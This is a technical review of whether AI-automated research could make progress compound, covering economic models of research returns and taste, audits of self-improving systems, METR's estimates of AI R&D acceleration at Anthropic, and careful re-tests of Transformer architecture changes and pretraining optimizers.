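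With a = 1.3 and d = 1, each doubling of A takes 81% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about five times as long as the first. With a = 1 and d = 1.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before.

Perfect screening can't meet this condition on its own. It keeps the compute per success at c, the compute for one test, however rare good ideas become, but it can't push it lower. If the success rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the screen's saving grows from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1,000, but that growth only offsets the lower success rate. With fixed compute, successes keep arriving at the same rate. If each success is smaller than the last, or needs a larger test, progress slows. For progress to accelerate, the laboratory needs better ideas, tests that use less compute, or more learning from each test.

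Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the main argument that a is larger than d in practice. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than the number of researchers must grow to sustain that pace. If AI systems replaced the researchers, the effective number of researchers would grow as fast as efficiency, and progress would speed up.

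This calculation counts people as the only research input. Rough figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 show how much this assumption matters. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while language model training became about three times as efficient each year. If progress was steady, d is the growth rate of the inputs divided by the growth rate of efficiency. The table gives three versions. The second row uses weights from a model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The third row gives compute the two-thirds share from the previous section. Compute is fixed in every row, so only the labour part of the input grows with A.

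| Research inputs counted | a, if AI work grows as A | a, if AI work grows as A to the power 1.3 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.77 |
| Researchers 0.55, compute 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Researchers one-third, compute two-thirds | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.05 |

Progress accelerates in the first row but not in the other two, even with Greenblatt's allowance for taste. For it to accelerate in those rows, AI work would have to grow as about the 1.7 power of efficiency in the second and the 3.1 power in the third. Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, but it did so between 2022 and 2025 too, so the measured value of d already includes that benefit.

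The inputs are shaky, however. The efficiency figure leaves out the large improvements made after the main training run. With Forethought's six-month doubling time, d in the second row drops to 0.76, just above the 0.72 for a. The figures also leave out research done outside the company, and they assume that a and d stay constant while AI changes radically. They still show that if compute matters about as much as labour, savings compound only if taste improves faster than Greenblatt guesses.

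### Taste as a stock that loses value

Oliver Sourbut, another AI researcher, offers a model in which taste is much harder to accumulate. He describes taste as a set of rules of thumb for thinking up, refining and choosing experiments. Researchers learn these rules by watching experiments, or from textbooks and colleagues. The rules apply only to work similar to the experiments they came from, so they lose value as the field moves on. Taste is also lost when people forget what they learned and when teams break up.

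This resembles an economist's model of machinery that wears out. Let N be the number of experiments a laboratory runs each year, e the amount it learns from each, and δ the fraction of its taste that goes out of date each year. Taste T then settles where learning balances loss:

$$T=\frac{eN}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 experiments a year, e = 1 and a loss of 25% a year, T settles at 4,000. An AI that learned twice as much from each experiment would raise T to 8,000. But if this made the field move twice as fast, and taste therefore went out of date twice as quickly, T would fall back to 4,000. For taste to compound with fixed compute, learning per experiment has to grow by a larger factor than the loss rate does as the field speeds up.

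Thinking harder doesn't easily get around this. Sourbut expects its returns to fall off quickly until new experimental results come in. In a simple model, a researcher generates many proposals and runs the best. If proposal quality follows a bell curve, the gains match those in the tuning table in the first section. Going from 50 proposals to 200 improves the best one by only half a standard deviation, even with a perfect judge. Sourbut accepts that real reasoning can do better, because a researcher can build on earlier proposals. A wide search would also be more worthwhile if idea quality were heavy-tailed.

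Greenblatt's proposal addresses part of the problem. A human researcher sees a small fraction of a laboratory's experiments, whereas a model could learn from all of them, and every copy would have the same experience. That would raise e a great deal, but perhaps only once. Further gains would have to come from models that learn more from the same number of results, and Sourbut agrees that such models could keep improving taste. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly taste goes out of date and how fast AI systems are getting better at learning from few examples. Nobody has measured either well. How well records from one setting predict results in another also matters.

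### What studies of self-improving systems show

Many research groups now build systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Some claim that the improver, the part that proposes the changes, also gets better, which is the claim that matters for compounding. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked the evidence in 90 studies that describe their own systems as self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison, nearly always with a favourable result. But only four had run an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of them, and the fourth had mixed results.

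Without such a comparison, a run of growing gains can be misleading. Chen and colleagues give an example with two starting systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first system and 0.8 to the second. If the old improver works on the first and the new one on the second, the new one looks eight times as good, even though the improvers are identical. A better improver can also look worse if it works on a system with little room left to improve.

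Selecting changes by noisy scores creates a second illusion. If a system tries 99 worthless changes and keeps each one that sets a new record score, it will keep about four on average, and its score will appear to rise by 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. This is the winner's curse again, and retesting on fresh questions removes it.

One of the four sound comparisons used MetaRSI. Its developers improved one copy of a system with the original improver and another copy with an updated version. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is evidence that a system can become better at improving systems, but it covers only one step. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations, find that the advantage keeps growing, and count the full cost. Two other studies come closer to repeating the comparison over several generations.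 They tested improvers from successive rounds on the same starting system and found that the later ones did better, but neither stated that the budgets were equal. Most of the 90 studies also used problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes it easier to tell good changes from bad ones than in most research.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence from a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of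 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than double the research labour, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. That takes four to nine times as much labour if labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If that many times the labour only doubles progress, adding labour alone has a weak effect,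 although the effect can still compound if AI labour grows fast enough.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli estimates that counting that growth cuts AI's share to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, the evidence for a loop that runs on fixed hardware is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

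The assessment contains even less evidence about selection. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. This describes faster testing and, if anything, less screening, since the time needed for coding used to force people to choose. The public can't check whether better choices also contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the report to mean that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly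 diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but he also notes that the analysis behind this is redacted.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a cleaner method on a smaller scale. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model helps more, but METR chose the problem for the participants.

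Evidence on how well AI chooses what to research is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. But Kokotajlo's argument requires the doubling time to shrink, and in this analysis it is constant. Companies were also adding compute and staff over the same months, so the trend doesn't show that better taste led to further improvements in taste. In their tests in political economy, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon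 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

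## Whether Transformer changes survive a shared training recipe

How much screening can save depends on how many unscreened ideas would fail. For published ideas, the closest thing to a measured success rate comes from the two large re-tests of Transformer changes mentioned earlier. Both used a fixed training recipe and built every change into one codebase.

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Normalization steps keep the numbers passing through the layers at a steady size. Most of the changes alter one of these pieces.

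### More than 40 changes at 223 million parameters

Narang and colleagues started from a model with 223 million parameters. They trained each variant to fill in missing passages of web text, using about 34 billion tokens, and then trained it further on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, writing summaries, and answering questions from memory. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. To estimate the noise, they ran the first eighth of training five times per variant. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

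Most of the few changes that helped were small (such as a different normalization), added parameters or slowed training, or came from the codebase used for the re-test.

SwiGLU, one of the clearest successes, is a small change to the feed-forward block. Noam Shazeer proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The standard block multiplies its input x by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

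$$\text{FFN}(x)=\left(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\right)W_2$$

Swish is a smooth alternative to setting negative numbers to zero, and ⊗ multiplies the two results element by element, so one controls how much of the other gets through. With the same number of parameters and about the same speed, SwiGLU lowered the early loss by 0.055, or 11 times the baseline's standard deviation. It also improved scores on all four tasks.

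The ideas from the home codebase included the Switch Transformer, which has about five times as many parameters as the baseline but uses only some of them for each token. Shazeer also co-wrote the re-test. Ideas from elsewhere lacked this advantage, so their measured success rate may be too low.

The task scores are too noisy for a reliable count of the variants that beat the baseline. Narang and colleagues trained each variant on SuperGLUE only once. The baseline scored 71.66 in the main results, but what appears to be the same design scored 74.14 in an appendix. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 28 beat the first score and 18 beat the second.

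### The attempt to rescue the Universal Transformer

The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the standard settings, its early loss was 2.40. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning-rate schedule, the model's width and other details. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one reached 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182.

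The search closed about 62% of the gap, an improvement of 0.135. That is more than twice SwiGLU's entire gain, so a poor configuration could easily hide a gain like SwiGLU's. However, the two successful configurations cut the repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger. Repetition was the idea under test, so much of the improvement may have come from abandoning most of it.

### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters

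In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (the paper counts 20 methods because it includes the baseline). They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and measured its average accuracy on 12 downstream benchmarks (tests of what a model can do after training). Three baseline runs with different seeds averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points.

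Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, seven scored within two of it, and six scored more than two below it. The largest gain was 0.9 points and the largest loss was 16.1.

To guard against lucky wins, Zhao and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Two gains remained significant, Softpick's 0.9 points and HybridNorm's 0.7. But when they trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters, training broke down with all three seeds within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps.

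Even these two gains are less certain than they look, because the correction treats the standard deviation of 0.21 as exact, though it was estimated from three runs. A t-test allows for this uncertainty, and neither gain passes it after correction. HybridNorm's single run at 1.2 billion parameters has a p-value of about 0.11 even before correction. Softpick's three runs give a p-value of 0.005, which becomes 0.10 after correction.

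The results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained seven other promising changes at that size, including Softpick, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their ranking differed from the one at the smaller size, where two of them had been indistinguishable from the baseline. All seven were compared with a single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every change would look better than it is. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, the run would have to be more than four standard deviations too low to explain even the smallest gain. This suggests that more than two of the 19 changes are real improvements.

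### Why Softpick worked and sigmoid attention failed

Attention gives each available token a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. When no token is relevant, the model still has to put the weight somewhere, and it often puts much of it on the first token. Zhao and colleagues coded Softpick as

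$$w_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where n is the number of tokens to choose from. Suppose there are four tokens and softmax gives them weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Subtracting 1/4 from each and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0. The less relevant tokens drop out, while the model can still concentrate on one token.

This isn't the formula that Softpick's inventors published. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, used

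$$w_i=\frac{\max(0,\,e^{z_i}-1)}{\sum_j\left|e^{z_j}-1\right|}$$

which drops every token with a score below zero. Their main aim was to stop weight piling up on the first token and to make models easier to compress. In their own tests, Softpick roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, losing between 2.5 and 6 points on four accuracy benchmarks. The best result in the re-test is therefore evidence for a new variant of Softpick and doesn't confirm a published gain.

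Sigmoid attention, the worst failure, also differed from the published version. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each token gets its weight independently of the others. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, recommended subtracting log n from each score first. With a billion parameters and sequences of about 2,000 tokens, this version averaged 49.5% on their benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Zhao and colleagues instead added a learned number b, which started at zero, and divided the result by n:

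$$\text{published: } w_i=\sigma(z_i-\log n)\qquad\qquad \text{re-test: } w_i=\frac{\sigma(z_i+b)}{n}$$

With 1,024 tokens, the published formula gives a token with a score of 10 a weight of 0.96. In the re-test's version, no token can have a weight above 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so it is much harder for the model to pick out one important token. Ramapuram and colleagues had already found that dividing by n made speech recognition worse in most of their tests. The 16-point loss is therefore weak evidence about the method they published.

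HybridNorm's breakdown raises the same doubt. In *HybridNorm*, Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present the full design, which also normalizes three sets of numbers inside attention. They argue that this makes training more stable, but Zhao and colleagues left it out. Zhao and colleagues also simplified Selective Attention and, as noted earlier, HyperConnections, so at least five of the 19 changes differed from the published methods.

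### When the loss looks fine and the benchmarks do not

Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, at 2.547 compared with 2.489. Its accuracy fell most on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 42% to nearly zero. Zhao and colleagues explain that the attention mechanism must find one particular earlier word for this task. The loss averages over every token, and a model can guess most tokens from grammar and nearby words. If one token in 50 needed an exact look-up and the loss on those tokens rose by 3, the average loss would rise by 0.06, about as much as it did here.

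Zhao and colleagues conclude that a ranking by loss would have placed sigmoid attention near the baseline. I think this understates how useful the loss is. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by 0.058, while Softpick and QK-Norm, two of the six nominal gains, lowered it by only 0.008 and 0.012. The loss would have shown that sigmoid attention failed, but not how badly. It would have been less useful for confirming the gains, because two baseline runs on different hardware differed by 0.015, more than either of these gains.

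Two other failed changes each lowered benchmark scores by about 6 points, although one raised the loss much more than the other. SSMax, which rescales the attention scores before softmax, raised the loss by 3%, while AttnRes, which changes how layers pass on their results, raised it by 13%.

Earlier studies had also found that loss does not fully predict downstream scores. Among the variants Narang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for SuperGLUE but only 0.69 for answering questions from memory. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) reported that some architectures have a good pretraining loss but do poorly on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined an earlier study and found that downstream performance scaled predictably only 39% of the time.

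*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. The results for SSMax and AttnRes contradict this, since both models had the same training data.

Differences in sequence length may also explain the gap, though Zhao and colleagues don't report testing this. The formulas for SSMax and sigmoid attention both include the sequence length, n. The training and validation sequences were 1,024 tokens long, but many benchmark questions are probably shorter, so the formulas may have behaved differently on the benchmarks. The gap may be real, but its size is doubtful because the task scores for sigmoid attention are inconsistent with the reported drop in its average. Even the largest drops in the paper's description would lower the average by about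 11 points, not 16.

### From these results to a success rate

The measured success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. The table applies several definitions to the two re-tests. For the older re-test, it uses the final loss of the 51 variants, where 0.015 is three times the baseline's standard deviation early in training.

| Re-test | Definition of success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
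| Narang and colleagues | Lower loss than the baseline | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| | Lower by at least 0.015 | 10 of 51 | 20% |
| | Lower by at least 0.015, with no added parameters or slowdown | 6 of 51 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Higher average score than the baseline | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| | More than two standard deviations higher | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| | Survives the Bonferroni correction | 2 of 19 | 11% |
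| | Survives and also trains at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% |

The count also includes closely related variants, so the six successes in the third row represent only two ideas. Five are versions of the gated feed-forward block, a family that includes SwiGLU. The sixth is RMSNorm, a simpler normalization.

Neither team tuned each change separately, which probably lowers the measured rate. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for each attention variant was the highest one at which training stayed stable. That rate can differ between methods. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to the output of attention. In one comparison at the same learning rate, the gated model scored 36.7% on a mathematics benchmark and the baseline 32.2%. At a rate about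 50% higher, the baseline's training failed, while the gated model reached 39.7%. Testing both models only at the lower rate would have shown a gain of 4.5 percentage points instead of 7.5.

Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit from a gate of this kind combined with QK-Norm. They used a learning rate of 0.0003, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 0.004 or more for models of 1.7 billion parameters. The two teams also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the learning rate may not explain the difference in results. Shared settings can also raise the measured success rate. If 0.0003 was too low for the baseline as well, changes that happen to suit a low rate could have shown false gains.

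Larger models may be less sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues found that the share of random settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. But at four or five characters per token, 0.1 bits per character equals about 0.3 in per-token loss, several times SwiGLU's gain, so a comparison using settings within that range could still miss a good idea. In a newer test with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu trained each design at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. The 64 runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours.

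Running most changes only once can make worthless changes look like gains and hide real ones. Softmax-Cap, one of the 19 changes, limits only extreme attention scores, and Zhao and colleagues say the limit almost never applied. Its run was therefore nearly a repeat of the baseline, yet it scored 0.25 points higher. Because the standard deviation is itself uncertain, a worthless change has roughly a one-in-nine chance of appearing more than two standard deviations better than the baseline. If 13 of the 19 changes were worthless, one or two of the six nominal gains would be luck. The Bonferroni correction removes most of these false gains but also rejects many real ones.

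Zhao and colleagues also chose the changes by hand. Three of the six nominal gains came from four changes they added to cover normalization, activation functions and gating better. Without those four, the share of nominal gains would have been 3 of 15, or 20%, instead of 32%. Every change needed a published test on a model of at least 500 million parameters, which probably makes the rate higher than it would be for untested ideas. But the selection included methods, such as sigmoid attention, whose inventors aimed only to match softmax's accuracy. Counting these as failures makes published claims of improvement look less reliable than they are.

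Finally, the newer baseline already included earlier successes, which lowers the measured success rate. It had both SwiGLU and RMSNorm, the two ideas that helped without extra resources in the first re-test. One of the 19 changes, ReLU², scored half a point above this baseline, which wasn't enough to remain significant after the correction. It would probably have counted as a clear improvement over the older feed-forward block.

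## Whether optimizers and efficient training methods survive equal compute budgets

The two Transformer re-tests varied the model but not the training method. Other researchers keep the model fixed and look for ways to train it with less compute. They may claim, for example, that a new method reaches the same loss with half the data. The evidence on these claims is better than that on Transformer changes, because several teams tuned every method separately, which neither re-test did.

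### What an optimizer does

An optimizer turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. After each batch of examples, the computer works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter grew slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter a small step against its gradient. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter w:

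$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t\qquad\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\frac{\eta\,m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here g is the gradient and η the learning rate. The first average, m, smooths out the noise from single batches. Dividing by the square root of v evens out the step sizes, so if one parameter's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 0.001, both move by about η. The factor 1 − ηλ applies weight decay, which pulls each parameter towards zero with a strength set by λ. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.

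AdamW treats every parameter on its own, although most of a Transformer's parameters sit in matrices. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, updates a whole matrix at once. It averages the gradients into a matrix M and, in effect, splits M into separate directions, each with its own strength:

$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}\qquad\qquad W_{t+1}\approx W_t-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Σ holds the strength of each direction in M, and leaving it out sets every strength to 1. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, an update along M would move almost entirely in the first, while Muon moves equally in all three.

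Computing this split exactly at every step would be slow. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference version, which first shrinks M so that no strength exceeds 1. It then uses matrix multiplication to replace each strength s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵, and repeats this for five rounds in total. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and ends at 0.71 in the fifth round, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

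SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, builds on an older method, Shampoo. It rotates the gradient matrix to a better set of axes, takes an Adam-style step there, and rotates the result back.

### Early re-tests and the learning-rate schedule

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2021), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig compared fifteen optimizers on eight tasks in more than 50,000 training runs. No optimizer was best on every task. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as picking one and tuning it.

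In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues tested two new optimizers, Lion and Sophia. They also tested other ways to save compute: layer stacking, which trains a shallow network first and copies its layers to build a deeper one; layer dropping, which skips some layers during training; and data selection, which uses only the examples that seem most worth learning from.

Dropping layers shortens a training step and choosing data lengthens it, so an equal number of steps isn't an equal amount of compute. Clock time depends on the machine, so Kaddour and colleagues timed a step of each method on one reference machine and used that time to calculate how many steps each run got, whichever machine it ran on. With a 24-hour budget, a method whose steps take 0.5 seconds on the reference machine gets 172,800 steps, and one whose steps take 0.6 seconds gets 144,000.

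They also gave the baseline a learning-rate schedule that fitted the budget. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards zero over a run, and the loss falls noticeably near the end, when the steps are small enough for the weights to settle. A baseline stopped halfway through a longer schedule misses that drop, which makes a method that has finished its schedule look better than it is. The gains from the efficient methods vanished when the baseline's learning rate had fully decayed by the end of the budget.

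### Eleven optimizers, each tuned separately

By 2025, papers on new optimizers commonly claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet few large models were trained with them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the AdamW baselines were weak. One example was the recipe OpenAI published in 2020 for GPT-3, which many optimizer papers had copied for their AdamW runs. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. The recipe's peak rate was 0.0006, whereas one of the study's tuned AdamW runs used 0.008. A paper that used the recipe as its baseline could therefore have reported a twofold gain just by tuning its own method's learning rate.

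Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their baseline was still weak because their code didn't fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with properly shuffled data. Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia for models under 500 million parameters.

They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly optimal for a fixed compute budget.

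Trying every combination of settings would have taken too much compute, so they tuned in three phases. In the first, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a range of values and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until nothing improved, and did this for every optimizer at six combinations of model size and amount of data. This showed which hyperparameters need different values at different scales. In the second phase, they re-tuned only those hyperparameters, at six more combinations. In the third, they fitted a formula to the best values found so far and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. AdamW's predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search at that size.

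To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. The speed-up is that number divided by the tokens the other optimizer used, which makes it a compute-equivalent gain measured in tokens. They compared only finished runs because rankings can flip as the learning rate falls. For the same reason, tests that are stopped early can rank optimizers wrongly.

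| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | none of significance | not tested |
| MARS, Cautious | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |

SOAP's claim came closest to the measured result, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

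Seven of the ten alternatives still beat a well-tuned AdamW at least slightly on the smaller models. Two of the other three, Lion and Adam-mini, are designed to save memory and roughly matched AdamW's speed, so only Sophia clearly failed at its purpose. The optimizers did much better than the new recurrent networks or metric-learning losses, though none came near a twofold speed-up.

The 1.2-billion-parameter results are less encouraging, because NAdamW, a small variation on AdamW that adds a form of look-ahead, did about as well as Muon and SOAP. The improvement in loss also did not raise the average score on ten downstream benchmarks, which was 67.2% for AdamW, 67.0% for Muon and 66.7% for NAdamW after the longest runs. The speed-ups are measured in tokens, so they leave out the extra computation that matrix-based optimizers do at each step. Good engineering can reduce this overhead to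 under 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold speed-up.

Wen and colleagues also extrapolated from their runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data.

### Why another benchmark ranks the optimizers differently

At almost the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best by a wide margin. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of the gradients to AdamW, and MARS corrects the gradient to reduce noise. Muon and SOAP ranked lower, and AdamW overtook SOAP in the longer runs.

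Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so the actual disagreement is only over MARS, which they placed below Muon and SOAP.

They attribute this largely to batch size, the number of tokens per training step. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers that reduce noise. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly at batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, mostly on a few graphics processors. Wen and colleagues had 128 of Google's AI chips, which are fully used only with large batches, so they used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. A team's hardware can therefore affect which optimizer it ranks first.

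But this explanation doesn't fit MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It ranked second with batches of a million tokens, where the noise should have mattered least.

Tuning explains the conflict better. For the 720-million-parameter model, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and, for some optimizers, not tuned again. At 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best. In a separate sweep by Semenov and colleagues on a small model, SOAP and their main version of Muon both did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried. Higher rates might have worked better still, so Semenov and colleagues' ranking may understate both optimizers.

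Implementation details and training settings can also change which optimizer wins. The original Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices it trained. In Semenov and colleagues' tests, a version with weight decay on all parameters did far better, so anyone who benchmarked the original code would have rejected a good optimizer. They also revisited an earlier comparison in which SOAP had beaten AdamW with very little weight decay, an extra term in the loss, and a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak. With more weight decay, no extra term, and a learning rate that fell to 1% of its peak, AdamW beat SOAP.

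### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

Small speed-ups are hard to measure because loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By that rule, a 1.1-fold speed-up lowers a loss of 3 by only about 0.015. Wen and colleagues treated any settings within 0.0064 of the best loss as nearly optimal, a margin equivalent to about 4% of compute. In their example of tuning AdamW, a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That drop is equivalent to about 20% of compute, twice Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters.

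Qiu and colleagues argue that the gain shrinks because the larger models are poorly tuned. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then adjusted the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion using rules that change the learning rate with a matrix's shape and weaken weight decay in wider networks. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When the researchers kept the settings constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

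Wen and colleagues' method leaves room for this objection. The only full search they describe at 1.2 billion parameters is for AdamW. As models grew, they re-tuned only the learning rate for Muon, so the weight-decay coefficient stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues say that a constant coefficient happens to suit AdamW but can be far from the best choice for Muon. They tested their own settings by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay in the larger models, and none of those changes helped.

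Some of the original team now accept part of this. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, link the shrinking gain to constant weight decay. In a modern Transformer, the direction of a weight matrix matters more than its size, because normalization largely cancels the size. But an update of a given size changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so it also controls how fast their direction changes.

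Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly. It holds the overall size of each matrix at its starting value R and makes every step a fixed fraction of that size:

$$W_{t+1}=R\cdot\text{Normalize}\big(W_t-\eta R\cdot\text{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

where u is the update from Muon or any other optimizer, and Normalize rescales a matrix to size 1. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10% over AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, and the gain grew with longer training. The inventors of Hyperball ran this test themselves, so an independent team still needs to repeat it.

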